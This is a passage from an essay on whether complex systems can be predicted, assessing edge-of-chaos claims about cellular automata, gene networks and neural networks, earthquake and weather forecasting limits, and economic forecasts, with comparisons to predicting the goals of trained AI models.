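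Mutation and recombination pushed the population in the same direction. Each rule has 128 entries, and about 95% of possible rules have roughly as many black entries as white ones, with a $\lambda$ between 0.41 and 0.59. When Mitchell and colleagues switched selection off, the population drifted to the middle within ten generations. With selection on, the population split into two peaks, because the easiest good strategy was lopsided. A typical successful rule turned the row white unless the row contained a large block of black cells, in which case the rule expanded the block. Other runs produced the mirror image.

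Mitchell and colleagues did not have all of Packard's settings, so their replication was not exact. They suspected that Packard's peaks came from features of his genetic algorithm, such as a higher mutation rate and the regular addition of new random rules. The argument from symmetry is more damaging than the failed replication because it shows that the right $\lambda$ depends on the task, so no result on this task could have shown that the critical values are good for computation in general.

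In a companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, the same three researchers said they had not disproved every version of the hypothesis. If it means that any rule capable of complex computation must be near a critical $\lambda$, the majority task is a counterexample. If it is about average behaviour, someone has to define the average and say how to measure computing ability. They also noted that Packard's was the only published experiment linking $\lambda$ directly to computing ability. Mitchell complained to Horgan about "a moving target", saying that proponents kept changing their definition in response to criticism.

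### Kauffman's prediction about cell types

The biologist Stuart Kauffman had applied a related idea to genes in 1969. In his model, each of $N$ genes is either on or off and receives input from $K$ randomly chosen genes. Each gene has a fixed, randomly chosen rule that sets its next state for every combination of inputs, and all genes update at once. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same cycle forever. This cycle is called an attractor, and it can consist of a single state that never changes. Kauffman identified attractors with cell types, since the cells of a body carry the same genes but differ in which ones are active.

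For example, suppose two genes switch each other off. If one is on and the other off, they stay that way, which gives two attractors and so two cell types. If both start on, both switch off, then both switch on again, and the cycle repeats. This third attractor exists only because the genes update at exactly the same moment.

The model has a precise boundary between order and chaos. Each gene influences $K$ others on average. If a rule's outputs are "on" with probability $p$, flipping one input changes the output with probability $2p(1-p)$. Flipping one gene therefore changes, on average,

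$$s = 2Kp(1-p)$$

genes at the next step. If $s$ is below 1, disturbances die out, and if it is above 1, they spread. When "on" and "off" are equally likely, $s = K/2$, so networks with two inputs per gene are critical.

In simulations of these critical networks, Kauffman found that the number of attractors grew as the square root of the number of genes. Biological data seemed to show the same relation between the number of cell types and the number of genes. Drossel (2007) explains in the review *Random Boolean Networks* that this was so satisfying because a model with random wiring and random rules appeared to follow the same law as real organisms.

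Both halves of the match turned out to be wrong. The biologists' figures relied on the assumption that the number of genes was proportional to the mass of DNA in a cell. Genome sequencing showed that it is not, and that higher organisms have far fewer genes than this assumption implied.

The mathematics failed too. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, proved that the average number of attractors grows faster than any power of $N$. They counted the cycles of each length $L$ separately and found that their average number grows as $N^{\gamma_L}$. When $L$ is an odd prime,

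$$\gamma_L = \frac{2^{L-1}-1}{3L}.$$

The exponent rises from 1 for cycles of length 5 to 3 for length 7 and 31 for length 11. For any fixed power of $N$, the number of cycles of some longer length will grow faster.

Kauffman found a square-root law because he sampled too few starting states. The original simulations tried at most 200 per network and missed most of the attractors, because very few starting states lead to them. When Samuelsson and Troein tried 100, they also found something very close to a square root, but when they tried more, the number of attractors grew faster.

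Fink and Sheldon have since proved, for the simpler critical case of one input per gene, that the average number of attractors grows as about $1.213^N$, or 21% with each additional gene (*Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, 2023). For two inputs, there is still only a lower bound, according to *Permutation theory governs long-term dynamics of critical Boolean networks* (2026).

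Bornholdt and Kauffman (2019) defended the old prediction in *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types*, arguing that real genes do not update in step and real cells are noisy. Two studies from 2005 had found that square-root scaling returns in networks with noise or staggered updates, because the many tiny attractors disappear. This is a reasonable point, since the third attractor in the two-gene example also vanishes once the genes update one at a time. But this repair to the model came after the original prediction had failed.

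The revised prediction does not fit especially well either. Bornholdt and Kauffman assumed that only regulatory genes matter and that their number grows as the 1.26 power of DNA content, so the number of cell types should grow as the 0.63 power. A hundredfold increase in DNA would then give 18 times as many cell types, but the measured exponent of 0.88 gives about 58 times as many. They also found it remarkable that the theory gives about 285 human cell types, but that is the square root of 81,000, their figure for all functional human genes, whereas they had used only regulatory genes to get the exponent.

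### Are gene networks near the boundary?

A weaker claim is that real gene networks are close to critical, however many cell types they produce. Biologists have used experimental results to build on-off models of many small gene circuits, so researchers can calculate the average sensitivity, $s$, of each one. Daniels, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this for 66 models in *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* and found values clustered around 1. Random networks with the same number of connections and the same share of "on" outputs were much more chaotic.

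Much of the difference comes from canalizing rules, in which one input can determine the output by itself. If gene B always turns on when gene A is on, B's other inputs have no effect while A is on, so disturbances that reach B through those inputs stop there. Such rules are common in the gene models but rare among random rules with many inputs.

Park, Costa and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, using 72 models from the same database. They objected to the treatment of source nodes, which represent conditions outside the circuit, such as the presence of a sugar. Nothing in the model regulates a source node, so if a researcher flips one, it stays flipped. Every source node therefore adds at least one lasting change to the count.

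Suppose a model has ten nodes, three of them sources. Flipping a source changes two nodes at the next step: the source itself and one it regulates. Of the other seven nodes, four pass on one change each and three pass on none. The average is $(6+4)/10 = 1$, which looks critical. Without the sources, the average is $4/7$, or 0.57, well inside the ordered range.

Park and colleagues found this effect in the real models, only nine of which had no source nodes. When they held the sources fixed, the distribution shifted clearly below 1. In a model of gut microbes, the sensitivity fell from about 1 to 0.39. They also followed disturbances over long periods rather than for a single step and found that most died out or had little effect on the cell's eventual state.

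Park and colleagues have the better argument about the models, because a change in a cell's surroundings is different from a disturbance inside it. In *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, Kadelka (2025) accepts the correction and concludes that gene networks may be more stable than researchers had thought. But the models cover isolated circuits, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that a whole cell might still be critical because of how its circuits connect. Bornholdt and Kauffman cite a study of living yeast that covered about 1,200 strains, each missing one gene. Based on the number of other genes affected, the study estimated the sensitivity at 0.89, which is close to the boundary but on the ordered side.

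Even a value near 1 would not show that evolution selects for being at the boundary. *On Networks and their Applications* (2024) argues that selection for robustness, together with enough variety in how often genes are active, is sufficient to put gene rules near the critical point. A preference for few inputs per gene makes the rules cluster more tightly there. Shalizi objects to the evolutionary story more directly in a notebook entry, *The Edge of Chaos*. Natural selection favors bacteria that can digest lactose when there is no other food, but it favors a good flow of information through their genes only where that helps them survive and reproduce.

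A similar hypothesis about the brain is that each firing neuron sets off about one other on average, so activity neither dies out at once nor takes over the whole network. Daniels and colleagues list neural firing among the systems in which researchers have reported near-critical behaviour. The hypothesis is appealing partly because critical networks produce cascades whose sizes follow a power law. But a power law in brain recordings, like one in a network's links, is not enough to identify its cause.

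### How deep a neural network can be

The idea has been much more successful in artificial neural networks. Deep networks (those with many layers) used to be very hard to train. Before training, engineers set the weights at random and choose how widely they vary. When two slightly different inputs pass through the layers, the difference between them shrinks if the weights vary little (the ordered phase) and grows if they vary a lot (the chaotic phase).

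Either result is bad for training. *Opening the Black Box* (2024) explains that information about the input dies out in the ordered phase and drowns in noise in the chaotic phase, so it cannot affect the error that training is supposed to reduce. Suppose the difference between two similar inputs shrinks to a fraction $\chi$ of its size at each layer. After $\ell$ layers it has shrunk to

$$\chi^{\ell} = e^{-\ell/\xi}, \qquad \text{where} \qquad \xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi}.$$

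The number $\xi$ is a depth scale, measured in layers. If $\chi$ is 0.9, $\xi$ is about 9.5 layers, and only 0.5% of the difference is left after 50 layers. If $\chi$ is 0.99, $\xi$ is about 100 layers, and 61% is left. At the boundary, where $\chi$ reaches 1, $\xi$ becomes infinite.

Schoenholz and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated such depth scales from the variances of the initial weights and biases (a bias is an adjustable constant added to a unit's input). They showed that the same scale governs the error signals that travel backwards through the network during training. They hypothesized that a network can be trained only if information can get all the way through, and tested this by training networks of many depths on two standard image collections, handwritten digits and small photographs. The theory predicts how deep a trainable network can be, even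 far from the boundary, and implies that a network of any depth can train if its initial weights are close enough to the boundary.

This is the strongest result in the edge-of-chaos literature. The theory predicts, before any experiment, how many layers a network can have and still be trained, so a network that trained well at many times that depth would count against it. Engineers can also use the theory to choose initial weights. However, it concerns networks of a simple design with random weights, and being able to train a network does not guarantee that it will learn the task well.

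### Language models trained on automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) revived the link with cellular automata in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to read rows of black and white cells, and trained separate copies to predict the behaviour of a single eight-entry rule each. They then froze the main part of each model, retrained its input and output layers, and tested it on two pattern puzzles and on predicting moves in strong players' chess games.

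Models trained on complex or chaotic rules generally did better than those trained on rules that soon froze or repeated. On the puzzles, their advantage was in learning faster, since most models eventually got nearly everything right. Models trained on complex rules were the best at chess. Models trained on some chaotic rules did poorly on chess and the harder puzzle. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" where data are hard but possible to predict.

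Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence that complex data helps than that there is a sweet spot. Their main statistical result is that performance rises with complexity. Their claim that it falls again rests largely on particular chaotic rules, of which they name 105, 146 and 150. Rules 105 and 150 are both parity rules, where the next state depends on whether the number of black cells among the three is odd or even, so changing any one cell always changes the result. The models may have done badly because of something peculiar to parity rather than because the data were too chaotic. Unlike Schoenholz and colleagues, who calculated trainable depth in advance, Zhang and colleagues also did not calculate beforehand where the sweet spot should be. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) extends this line of work to automata whose update rule is a small neural network.

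### What the successful versions have in common

The deep-network theory rests on the assumption that weights are random, and it succeeded partly because engineers do draw a network's initial weights at random. Kauffman made a similar assumption about gene networks, but evolution has shaped them, and Daniels and colleagues found that the random-network formula gives the wrong sensitivity for most of them. Packard's experiment had a similar weakness, because Langton's critical values came from averages over random rules, while a genetic algorithm selects rules that are unusually good at one task.

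Precise definitions also helped. Mitchell and colleagues mention an earlier success by Karl Young and Mitchell's co-author James Crutchfield. Crutchfield and Young studied the logistic map, a simple equation that becomes chaotic when its one parameter passes a known value. They measured complexity by the kind of grammar needed to describe the sequence of numbers the equation produces. At the onset of chaos, the sequence abruptly required a more powerful grammar. Both the boundary and the measure were exact, and the result did not depend on any claim that evolution drives systems to that boundary.

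The deep-network result shows that theory can predict something useful about training without tracking individual weights. But the calculation applies to the network before training, when its weights are still random. The training data then change those weights, much as selection changes genes. An engineer can use the theory to predict whether a 200-layer network is likely to train, but not which goals the trained network will have.

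## Earthquakes and weather

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that nobody could ever forecast daily weather more than a few weeks ahead. In 1997, four geophysicists argued that nobody could predict individual earthquakes at all. The argument about AI goals has the same form: a system has many interacting parts, tiny details decide what it does, and nobody can know them all. A good deal of evidence on the two older arguments has since accumulated, and it supports the one about weather much more firmly.

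### The sandpile model

The earthquake argument relies on self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems evolve on their own to a state in which disturbances of every size occur. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed it in *Self-Organized Criticality* (1987) to explain why things as different as the flow of the Nile and the brightness of stars fluctuate over both short and long periods. They illustrated it with a pile of sand and tested it in simulations on a grid.

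Each cell of the grid holds a whole number $z$, which one can picture as a number of grains. In the version that *Self-organized criticality*, a 1999 review, describes, grains fall one at a time on randomly chosen cells. A cell that reaches four grains topples, passing one to each of its four neighbours:

$$z(x,y) \to z(x,y) - 4, \qquad z(x \pm 1, y) \to z(x \pm 1, y) + 1, \qquad z(x, y \pm 1) \to z(x, y \pm 1) + 1.$$

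Grains that go over the edge are lost. If a neighbour now has four grains, it topples too, and the avalanche goes on until every cell holds three or fewer.

Suppose the grid is three cells by three, with three grains in every cell, and a grain lands on the middle cell. The middle cell topples and brings the four cells beside it to four grains each. Those four topple, which refills the middle cell and overloads the corners, so the middle cell and the corners topple too. Cells topple ten times in total, and 12 of the 28 grains fall off the grid. If the next grain also lands on the middle cell, nothing topples, because that cell is now empty.

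A sparse sandpile absorbs most of the grains that land on it and fills up, while an overfull one sheds grains in large avalanches. The pile therefore settles between these extremes, in a state Bak and colleagues described as "barely stable". On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, they disturbed single cells and counted how many others each disturbance reached. The counts roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 0.98, so a disturbance that reached 10 cells was about ten times as common as one that reached 100. The sandpile reached its critical state without any adjustment, whereas a magnet must be set to exactly the right temperature to reach its critical point. Bak and colleagues thought the same mechanism might operate very widely, because their arguments "do not depend on the details" of the physical system.

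### Sand, rice and fossils

Researchers had already experimented with real sand, with ambiguous results, when Frette, Christensen and Malthe-Sørenssen published their experiments on rice in 1996. The rice piles showed self-organized criticality with long grains but not with less elongated ones. Frette and colleagues concluded that the behaviour is less universal than its proponents had supposed and depends on how moving grains lose energy. The grid model omits this energy loss, since a cell topples in the same way however fast its grains are moving.

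Later experiments gave similar results. Aegerter, Günther and Wijngaarden (2003), in *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality*, found features of self-organized criticality in a three-dimensional rice pile. *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* compares rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Three of the four seemed to produce power-law avalanches "at superficial inspection", but closer study found self-organized criticality only in rice. The sandpile model therefore describes long-grained rice fairly well, but it is doubtful as a description of sand.

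Researchers also applied the idea to mass extinctions. If species depend on one another, the loss of one might set off an avalanche of others, and large extinctions could happen without a special cause such as an asteroid. In 1997, a team including Ricard Solé and Bak reported in *Nature* that extinctions in the fossil record fluctuated as self-organized criticality predicts, with slow variations stronger than fast ones in a regular proportion.

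James Kirchner and Anne Weil showed in 1998 that this pattern came from the way the team had prepared the data. Fossil counts exist only for geological stages of unequal length, and the team had filled the gaps by interpolation to get evenly spaced values. Values on a line between two real data points resemble their neighbours, so interpolation adds slow variation even to random numbers. Kirchner and Weil's result removed the evidence that extinctions follow this statistical law, though it does not prove that extinctions never cascade.

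### The case against earthquake prediction

Earthquakes look like a better match for the model. The slow movement of the Earth's plates adds stress, as falling grains add height, and a fault slips when the stress is too great, which can overload the rock nearby. The sizes of earthquakes also follow a simple rule, the Gutenberg–Richter law. If $N$ is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude $M$ in a region over some period, then

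$$\log_{10} N = a - bM,$$

where $a$ depends on how active the region is and $b$ is usually close to 1. Each extra unit of magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. One unit also means about 32 times as much energy, so the number of earthquakes that release at least energy $E$ is roughly proportional to $E^{-2/3}$, which is a power law.

Geller, Jackson and colleagues used this resemblance in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997) to argue that nobody can predict the time, place and magnitude of a future earthquake within stated limits. They reasoned that large earthquakes would be predictable only if some unusual physical state came before them. But if the Earth is in a self-organized critical state, any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of the rock throughout a large volume, and nobody can measure them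 all.

The claim that the Earth is in such a state is the weak part of the argument. Geller and colleagues supported it with the consensus of a 1996 meeting in London and with the distribution of earthquake sizes, which follows a power law for all but the largest earthquakes. Many mechanisms produce power laws, as the dispute over networks showed, so the distribution does not establish that the Earth is in that state.

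Even if the Earth were in a critical state, that alone would not make earthquakes unpredictable. Anyone who can count the grains in the three-by-three example can work out the avalanche exactly, and can tell that the next grain on the middle cell will do nothing. Prediction fails only for someone who cannot see the grains. Seismologists are in a similar position because they mostly cannot measure faults directly. Geller and colleagues also mention this, and add that there is no quantitative theory for turning such measurements into predictions. Both obstacles would remain if self-organized criticality turned out to be wrong.

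Their best evidence is the record of failed attempts to predict earthquakes. Researchers had proposed thousands of precursors, from changes in groundwater to the behaviour of animals, nearly always after the earthquake. A group of prediction researchers invited nominations for precursors that met strict criteria and received 31, none of which fully qualified. Chinese seismologists claimed to have predicted the Haicheng earthquake of 1975 in time to save almost everyone, but an official Chinese publication later gave the death toll as 1,328. No prediction preceded the Tangshan earthquake the next year, which killed at least 240,000 people. *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (Kagan 1997) also called the search for precursors that forecast an earthquake's size "fruitless".

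Geller and colleagues asked whether earthquake prediction was inherently impossible or just extremely difficult, and answered that in practice it made no difference. That answer is reasonable for someone deciding what research to fund next year, but the difference matters over a longer period, because better instruments can make a difficult prediction feasible.

### What the critics said

Wyss made this objection in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, a reply published in *Science* that October. He compared the sceptics to the experts who told Columbus that he could not reach India by sailing west, but the comparison is weak because Columbus did not reach India. Wyss's better argument was about foreshocks, the smaller earthquakes that come before 10% to 30% of large ones. They show that some large earthquakes do have precursors. But most small earthquakes are not foreshocks, and nobody has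 a reliable way to tell beforehand which ones are.

In 1999, *Nature* held an online debate on whether reliably predicting individual earthquakes was a realistic scientific goal. One participant likened earthquake prediction to alchemy, according to New Statesman (2001). In the opening contribution, translated into Turkish as *Tek Tek Depremleri Güvenilir bir Şekilde Öndeyilemek Gerçekçi bir Hedef mi?*, the seismologist Ian Main observed that some natural disasters give warning. Before Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, the ground moved by up to a metre a day, gas and steam escaped, and thousands of small earthquakes shook the volcano. A volcano is complicated too, so complexity alone doesn't rule out useful warnings. Researchers have to find out case by case whether there is a measurable signal.

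Another objection concerned the meaning of "prediction". Sykes, Shaw and Scholz (1999), in *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction*, argued that it should cover timescales from seconds to decades, because people can use warnings on all of them. This is partly a dispute about what to call long-term estimates, since Geller and colleagues had themselves endorsed statistical estimates of the earthquakes a region should expect over 30 to 100 years, which engineers need when they design buildings.

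### What seismologists can still forecast

The Gutenberg–Richter law gives useful forecasts without any theory of why it holds. If a region has had 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the last few decades, forecasters should expect about ten of magnitude 6 or more over a similar period, and about one of magnitude 7 or more. Nobody can say which fault will produce the largest one or when.

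Aftershocks follow a second regularity, which the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori described in 1894. In its modern form, the rate of aftershocks $t$ days after the main earthquake is

$$n(t) = \frac{K}{(t+c)^p},$$

where $K$ and $c$ vary from one earthquake to another and $p$ is close to 1. Suppose aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more are arriving at 100 a day after one day. If $c$ is small, they will be arriving at about 10 a day after ten days, and by the Gutenberg–Richter law about one of those ten will reach magnitude 4.

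Seismologists combine the two laws in models that treat every earthquake as a possible source of further ones. These models give probabilities for each place and period, and anyone can score them afterwards by how much probability they gave to what happened. They also allow a small earthquake to set off a larger one, as the sandpile analogy suggests, so the picture that Geller and colleagues used to argue against prediction can also help forecast earthquake rates.

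### How errors limit a weather forecast

Weather forecasters start with a much better view of their system than seismologists have, though still an imperfect one. Suppose the initial error in a forecast is $e_0$, errors double every $d$ days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$. Then

$$e_0 \, 2^{T/d} = E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = d \, \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0},$$

where $T$ is the number of days for which the forecast is useful. Data ten times better would lengthen $T$ by $d \log_2 10$, or about $3.3d$. If errors double every two days, that is 6.6 extra days.

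On this formula, chaos in this simple sense sets no final limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, because each further tenfold improvement in the data adds another 6.6 days. Long forecasts would still be very difficult, since 66 extra days would take data ten billion times better.

Meteorologists also had to measure the doubling time. Lorenz (1982) pointed out that the weather's irregularity proves that small errors grow, but "does not reveal the range" at which forecasts fail. Researchers estimated the rate by running a computer model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting states and measuring how fast the two runs separated. Lorenz (1975) reports in *Climatic Predictability* that the first simple models gave a doubling time of about four days, and that later models of the global atmosphere generally gave two to four. Vonich and Hakim (2025) explain in *Atmospheric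 Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that the familiar two-week limit came from an early model in which errors doubled every five days.

### Why the limit may be finite

Lorenz made a more radical argument in 1969. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A forecast of a storm system's position may stay accurate for days, while a forecast of one cloud inside it fails within hours. The errors in small features then spread to larger ones. Lorenz estimated in 1975 that errors at the smallest scales reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day they produce large-scale errors of roughly one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days. Perfect measurements of the large-scale weather would not prevent this, so forecasts would be limited to a few weeks at most.

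Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple calculation. A computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose perfect observations and the present boxes allow a seven-day forecast. Halving the width of the boxes brings in smaller features, but errors in these features grow twice as fast, so the gain is only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and so on:

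$$7\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

However small the boxes become, the forecast never lasts longer than two weeks.

The sum converges only because each gain is smaller than the one before, and this depends on how the energy of the wind is spread over different scales. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, set out the reasoning. Let $k$ be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so that a large $k$ means small features, and let $E(k)$ be the energy at that scale. The only combination of the two with the units of time is

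$$\tau(k) \sim \left(k^3 E(k)\right)^{-1/2}.$$

Lorenz assumed that $E(k)$ is proportional to $k^{-5/3}$, which makes $\tau$ proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. Each halving of scale then adds about 63% as much time as the previous one, and the total is about 2.7 times the first term. If $E(k)$ fell as $k^{-3}$ instead, $\tau$ would be the same at every scale and the total would grow without limit. Lorenz's claim therefore depends on how $E(k)$ falls with $k$, which meteorologists can measure.

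Several objections have made the claim more precise. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* identifies the main one, that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not match them. Leung and colleagues reply that earlier work found the energy distribution to matter much more than the choice of equations. They also address a proof that two-dimensional flow is predictable indefinitely if the initial error is small enough. The proof holds, but applying it would require forecasters to resolve motions down to the scale at which friction within the air smooths them out, which is impossible in practice. *Butterfly effects*, a letter to Physics Today, argues that the same friction would prevent a real butterfly from causing a distant tornado.

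Results from Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that large-scale errors in the starting state may often limit forecasts before errors from the smallest scales have had time to spread to larger ones. If so, better observations would improve forecasts more than Lorenz's argument suggests.

Forecasts have improved by roughly a day per decade since about 1980, so a six-day forecast has been about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Estimates of the limit have also risen a little. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 study in which cutting the initial error tenfold extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. They also cite simulations in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All of these estimates are in weeks, and forecasters have not yet reached them.

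### A test with machine learning

Vonich and Hakim tried to exceed the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating this many times. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than the originals, and even the worst case improved by 77%.

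For 61 of these starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual departures. The adjusted forecasts stayed above that threshold for 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method needs the later weather to find the starting state. Vonich and Hakim claimed only that such starting states exist. They argued that if small-scale errors make every forecast useless within two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that follows the real atmosphere for a month.

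However, a starting state can fit the later weather by cancelling out the model's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim checked for this by giving the adjusted states to a second AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in Pangu-Weather's error was 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim have since weakened their own case in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They first adjusted a small part of the model instead of the starting state. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state, so a close fit does not show whether the model or the starting state was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Under this rule,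 adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Vonich and Hakim now say that their results raise uncertainty about whether the 30-day forecasts show a longer limit, because some of the fit may be overfitting to accidents of one stretch of weather.

These models may also be unable to test Lorenz's limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the rapid growth of very small errors that physics-based models show. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. In a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data.

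Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shortened, tiny errors grew faster and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of this drop may come from errors added at each step, since the 1-hour version runs 24 times as often as the 24-hour version. But in the simplified atmosphere, networks given only the slow variables behaved mostly like ordinary AI weather models even at the shortest step, so the number of steps is probably not the whole explanation.

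Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions without inheriting their errors. This gives forecasters a practical way to get closer to the two-week limit and suggests that theories of the limit should be re-examined, but it does not show that the real atmosphere lacks the small-scale errors. The two-week figure was always approximate, and the month-long fits have not overturned it.

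### Why averages can be easier to forecast

Nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on a particular day next July, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer than January. The tilt of the Earth determines how much sunlight the city receives each month, and a small error in measuring today's weather does not change that. Two computer simulations that start from almost identical conditions will produce different storms next July but nearly the same average temperature for the month.

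Averaging also removes much of the unpredictable variation. If single values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent values has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and weather a week apart is practically unrelated. A 90-day winter then has about 13 independent values, and its average has a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees. A change that warmed every day by 3 degrees would be hard to notice on any one day but fairly clear in the winter average.

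In 1975, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. Predictions of the first kind are about how the statistics of the weather will actually change, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. Predictions of the second kind are about how those statistics would respond to a given change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. These are conditional, so they can be right even if the given change never happens.

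Slowly changing parts of the system help with the first kind. Sea temperatures change more slowly than the air and influence it, so they can make some forecasting possible beyond the two-week limit. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, built an AI model that forecasts only slowly varying components and ignores fine detail. It roughly matched the leading European physics-based system overall and beat it on several measures at five to six weeks, a range at which ordinary AI weather models do poorly.

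Averages are not always predictable. Lorenz warned that the climate, too, becomes unpredictable at long enough range, and that a system might stay in one climate for a long time before changing to another with no obvious outside cause. To predict an average, forecasters need some reason to think it depends on things they know, such as sunlight or sea temperatures, and they need to check that it does.

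Forecasters can also estimate how uncertain a particular forecast is. Palmer explains that weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The closer together the results stay, the more predictable the weather is at that time. Relief agencies now send supplies ahead of a disaster when its forecast probability passes a preset threshold, without needing to know exactly what will happen.

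### Resemblance and measurement

The weather argument specifies a quantity (the error in a forecast), the rate at which it doubles, and the time by which the forecast fails. Researchers can check each of these separately and detect a mistake in any one. Estimates of the doubling time have varied between two and five days. The estimated limit has risen from two weeks to somewhat more, and it was definite enough for Vonich and Hakim to try to refute it.

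The argument from criticality has no such numbers for how much more warning seismologists would get from measuring the stress on a fault ten times more accurately, or for how far ahead prediction becomes impossible. Its case for unpredictability rests on a resemblance between earthquakes and a model that fits piles of rice better than piles of sand. The sceptics' practical conclusion had much stronger support than this argument alone, because predictions had also failed for a century and nobody could observe the system properly.

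The argument about AI goals is closer to the earthquake argument. To make it like the weather argument, someone would have to choose a measure of a model's goals, find how quickly small changes in the data or initial weights alter it, and say when a forecast made before training stops being useful. AI researchers are better placed to do this than seismologists, who cannot rerun an earthquake with slightly different stresses, because they can train a small model many times, changing one thing at a time.

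## Forecasts about economies and societies

Complexity scientists have argued that economies and societies are hard to predict, but some have also published dated forecasts of recessions, prices and riots. A dated forecast can be checked against data that played no part in forming it (an out-of-sample test), so it is better evidence than a pattern someone finds afterwards. But a forecast can come true without showing any skill, as when someone predicts a dry day in the Sahara. A forecast shows skill only if it is more accurate than a simple method, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the recent trend will continue.

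### The fall in British output in 2020

When the Covid-19 lockdowns began, a group that included Doyne Farmer of Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute built a model to estimate how far output would fall. The model, described in *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021), divides the British economy into 55 industries. Each simulated day, industries hire or lay off workers, and households and industries place orders. Each industry then produces as much as its workers and its stocks of inputs allow. If it cannot fill every order, it divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their orders.

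The hard part was deciding which missing inputs would stop production. Steel companies buy restaurant meals for their staff and clients, so a model that treats every input as essential would shut down steel mills when restaurants close. Some standard alternatives make the opposite mistake and let a steel company replace iron with restaurant meals. The group asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for two months, and let only those inputs limit production.

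On 21 May 2020, the group forecast that output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The Office for National Statistics later estimated the fall at 22.1%.

| Forecast in May 2020 | Predicted fall | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The 55-industry model | 21.5% | 0.6 |
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 |
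| No change | 0% | 22.1 |

This is an impressive result, but it is only one number for one country. The quarter was also more than half over by 21 May, although the rival forecasts date from the same month. And the average of the two professional forecasts, 23.3%, was off by only 1.2 points.

Pichler and colleagues asked how much of their success was luck. Their forecasts for individual industries were off by about 14 percentage points on average, so many errors must have cancelled out in the total. Even a version they chose with hindsight did badly on vehicle manufacturing and air transport. The total also depended on balancing the size of the assumed shocks against how strictly the model treated inputs as essential. When they assumed severe shocks and made every input essential, the simulated economy almost completely collapsed. But none of the versions they built with hindsight predicted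 the total much better than the original, so the original's accuracy does not look like the result of one lucky setting among many bad ones.

### The cost of technologies

Technology costs offer many more tests. An experience curve is a rule that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the percentage is 20, a product that costs \$100 after 1,000 units will cost \$80 after 2,000 and \$64 after 4,000. The rule is a power law, like the curves AI developers use to forecast how a language model's errors shrink with more training.

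Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested an even simpler rule that ignores production and extends the trend over time. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the cost in year $t$. The forecaster calculates the average yearly change over the last $m$ years and assumes that it will continue for another $\tau$ years:

$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\,\tau, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}.$$

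If each year also brings an independent random surprise with standard deviation $K$, the expected squared error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

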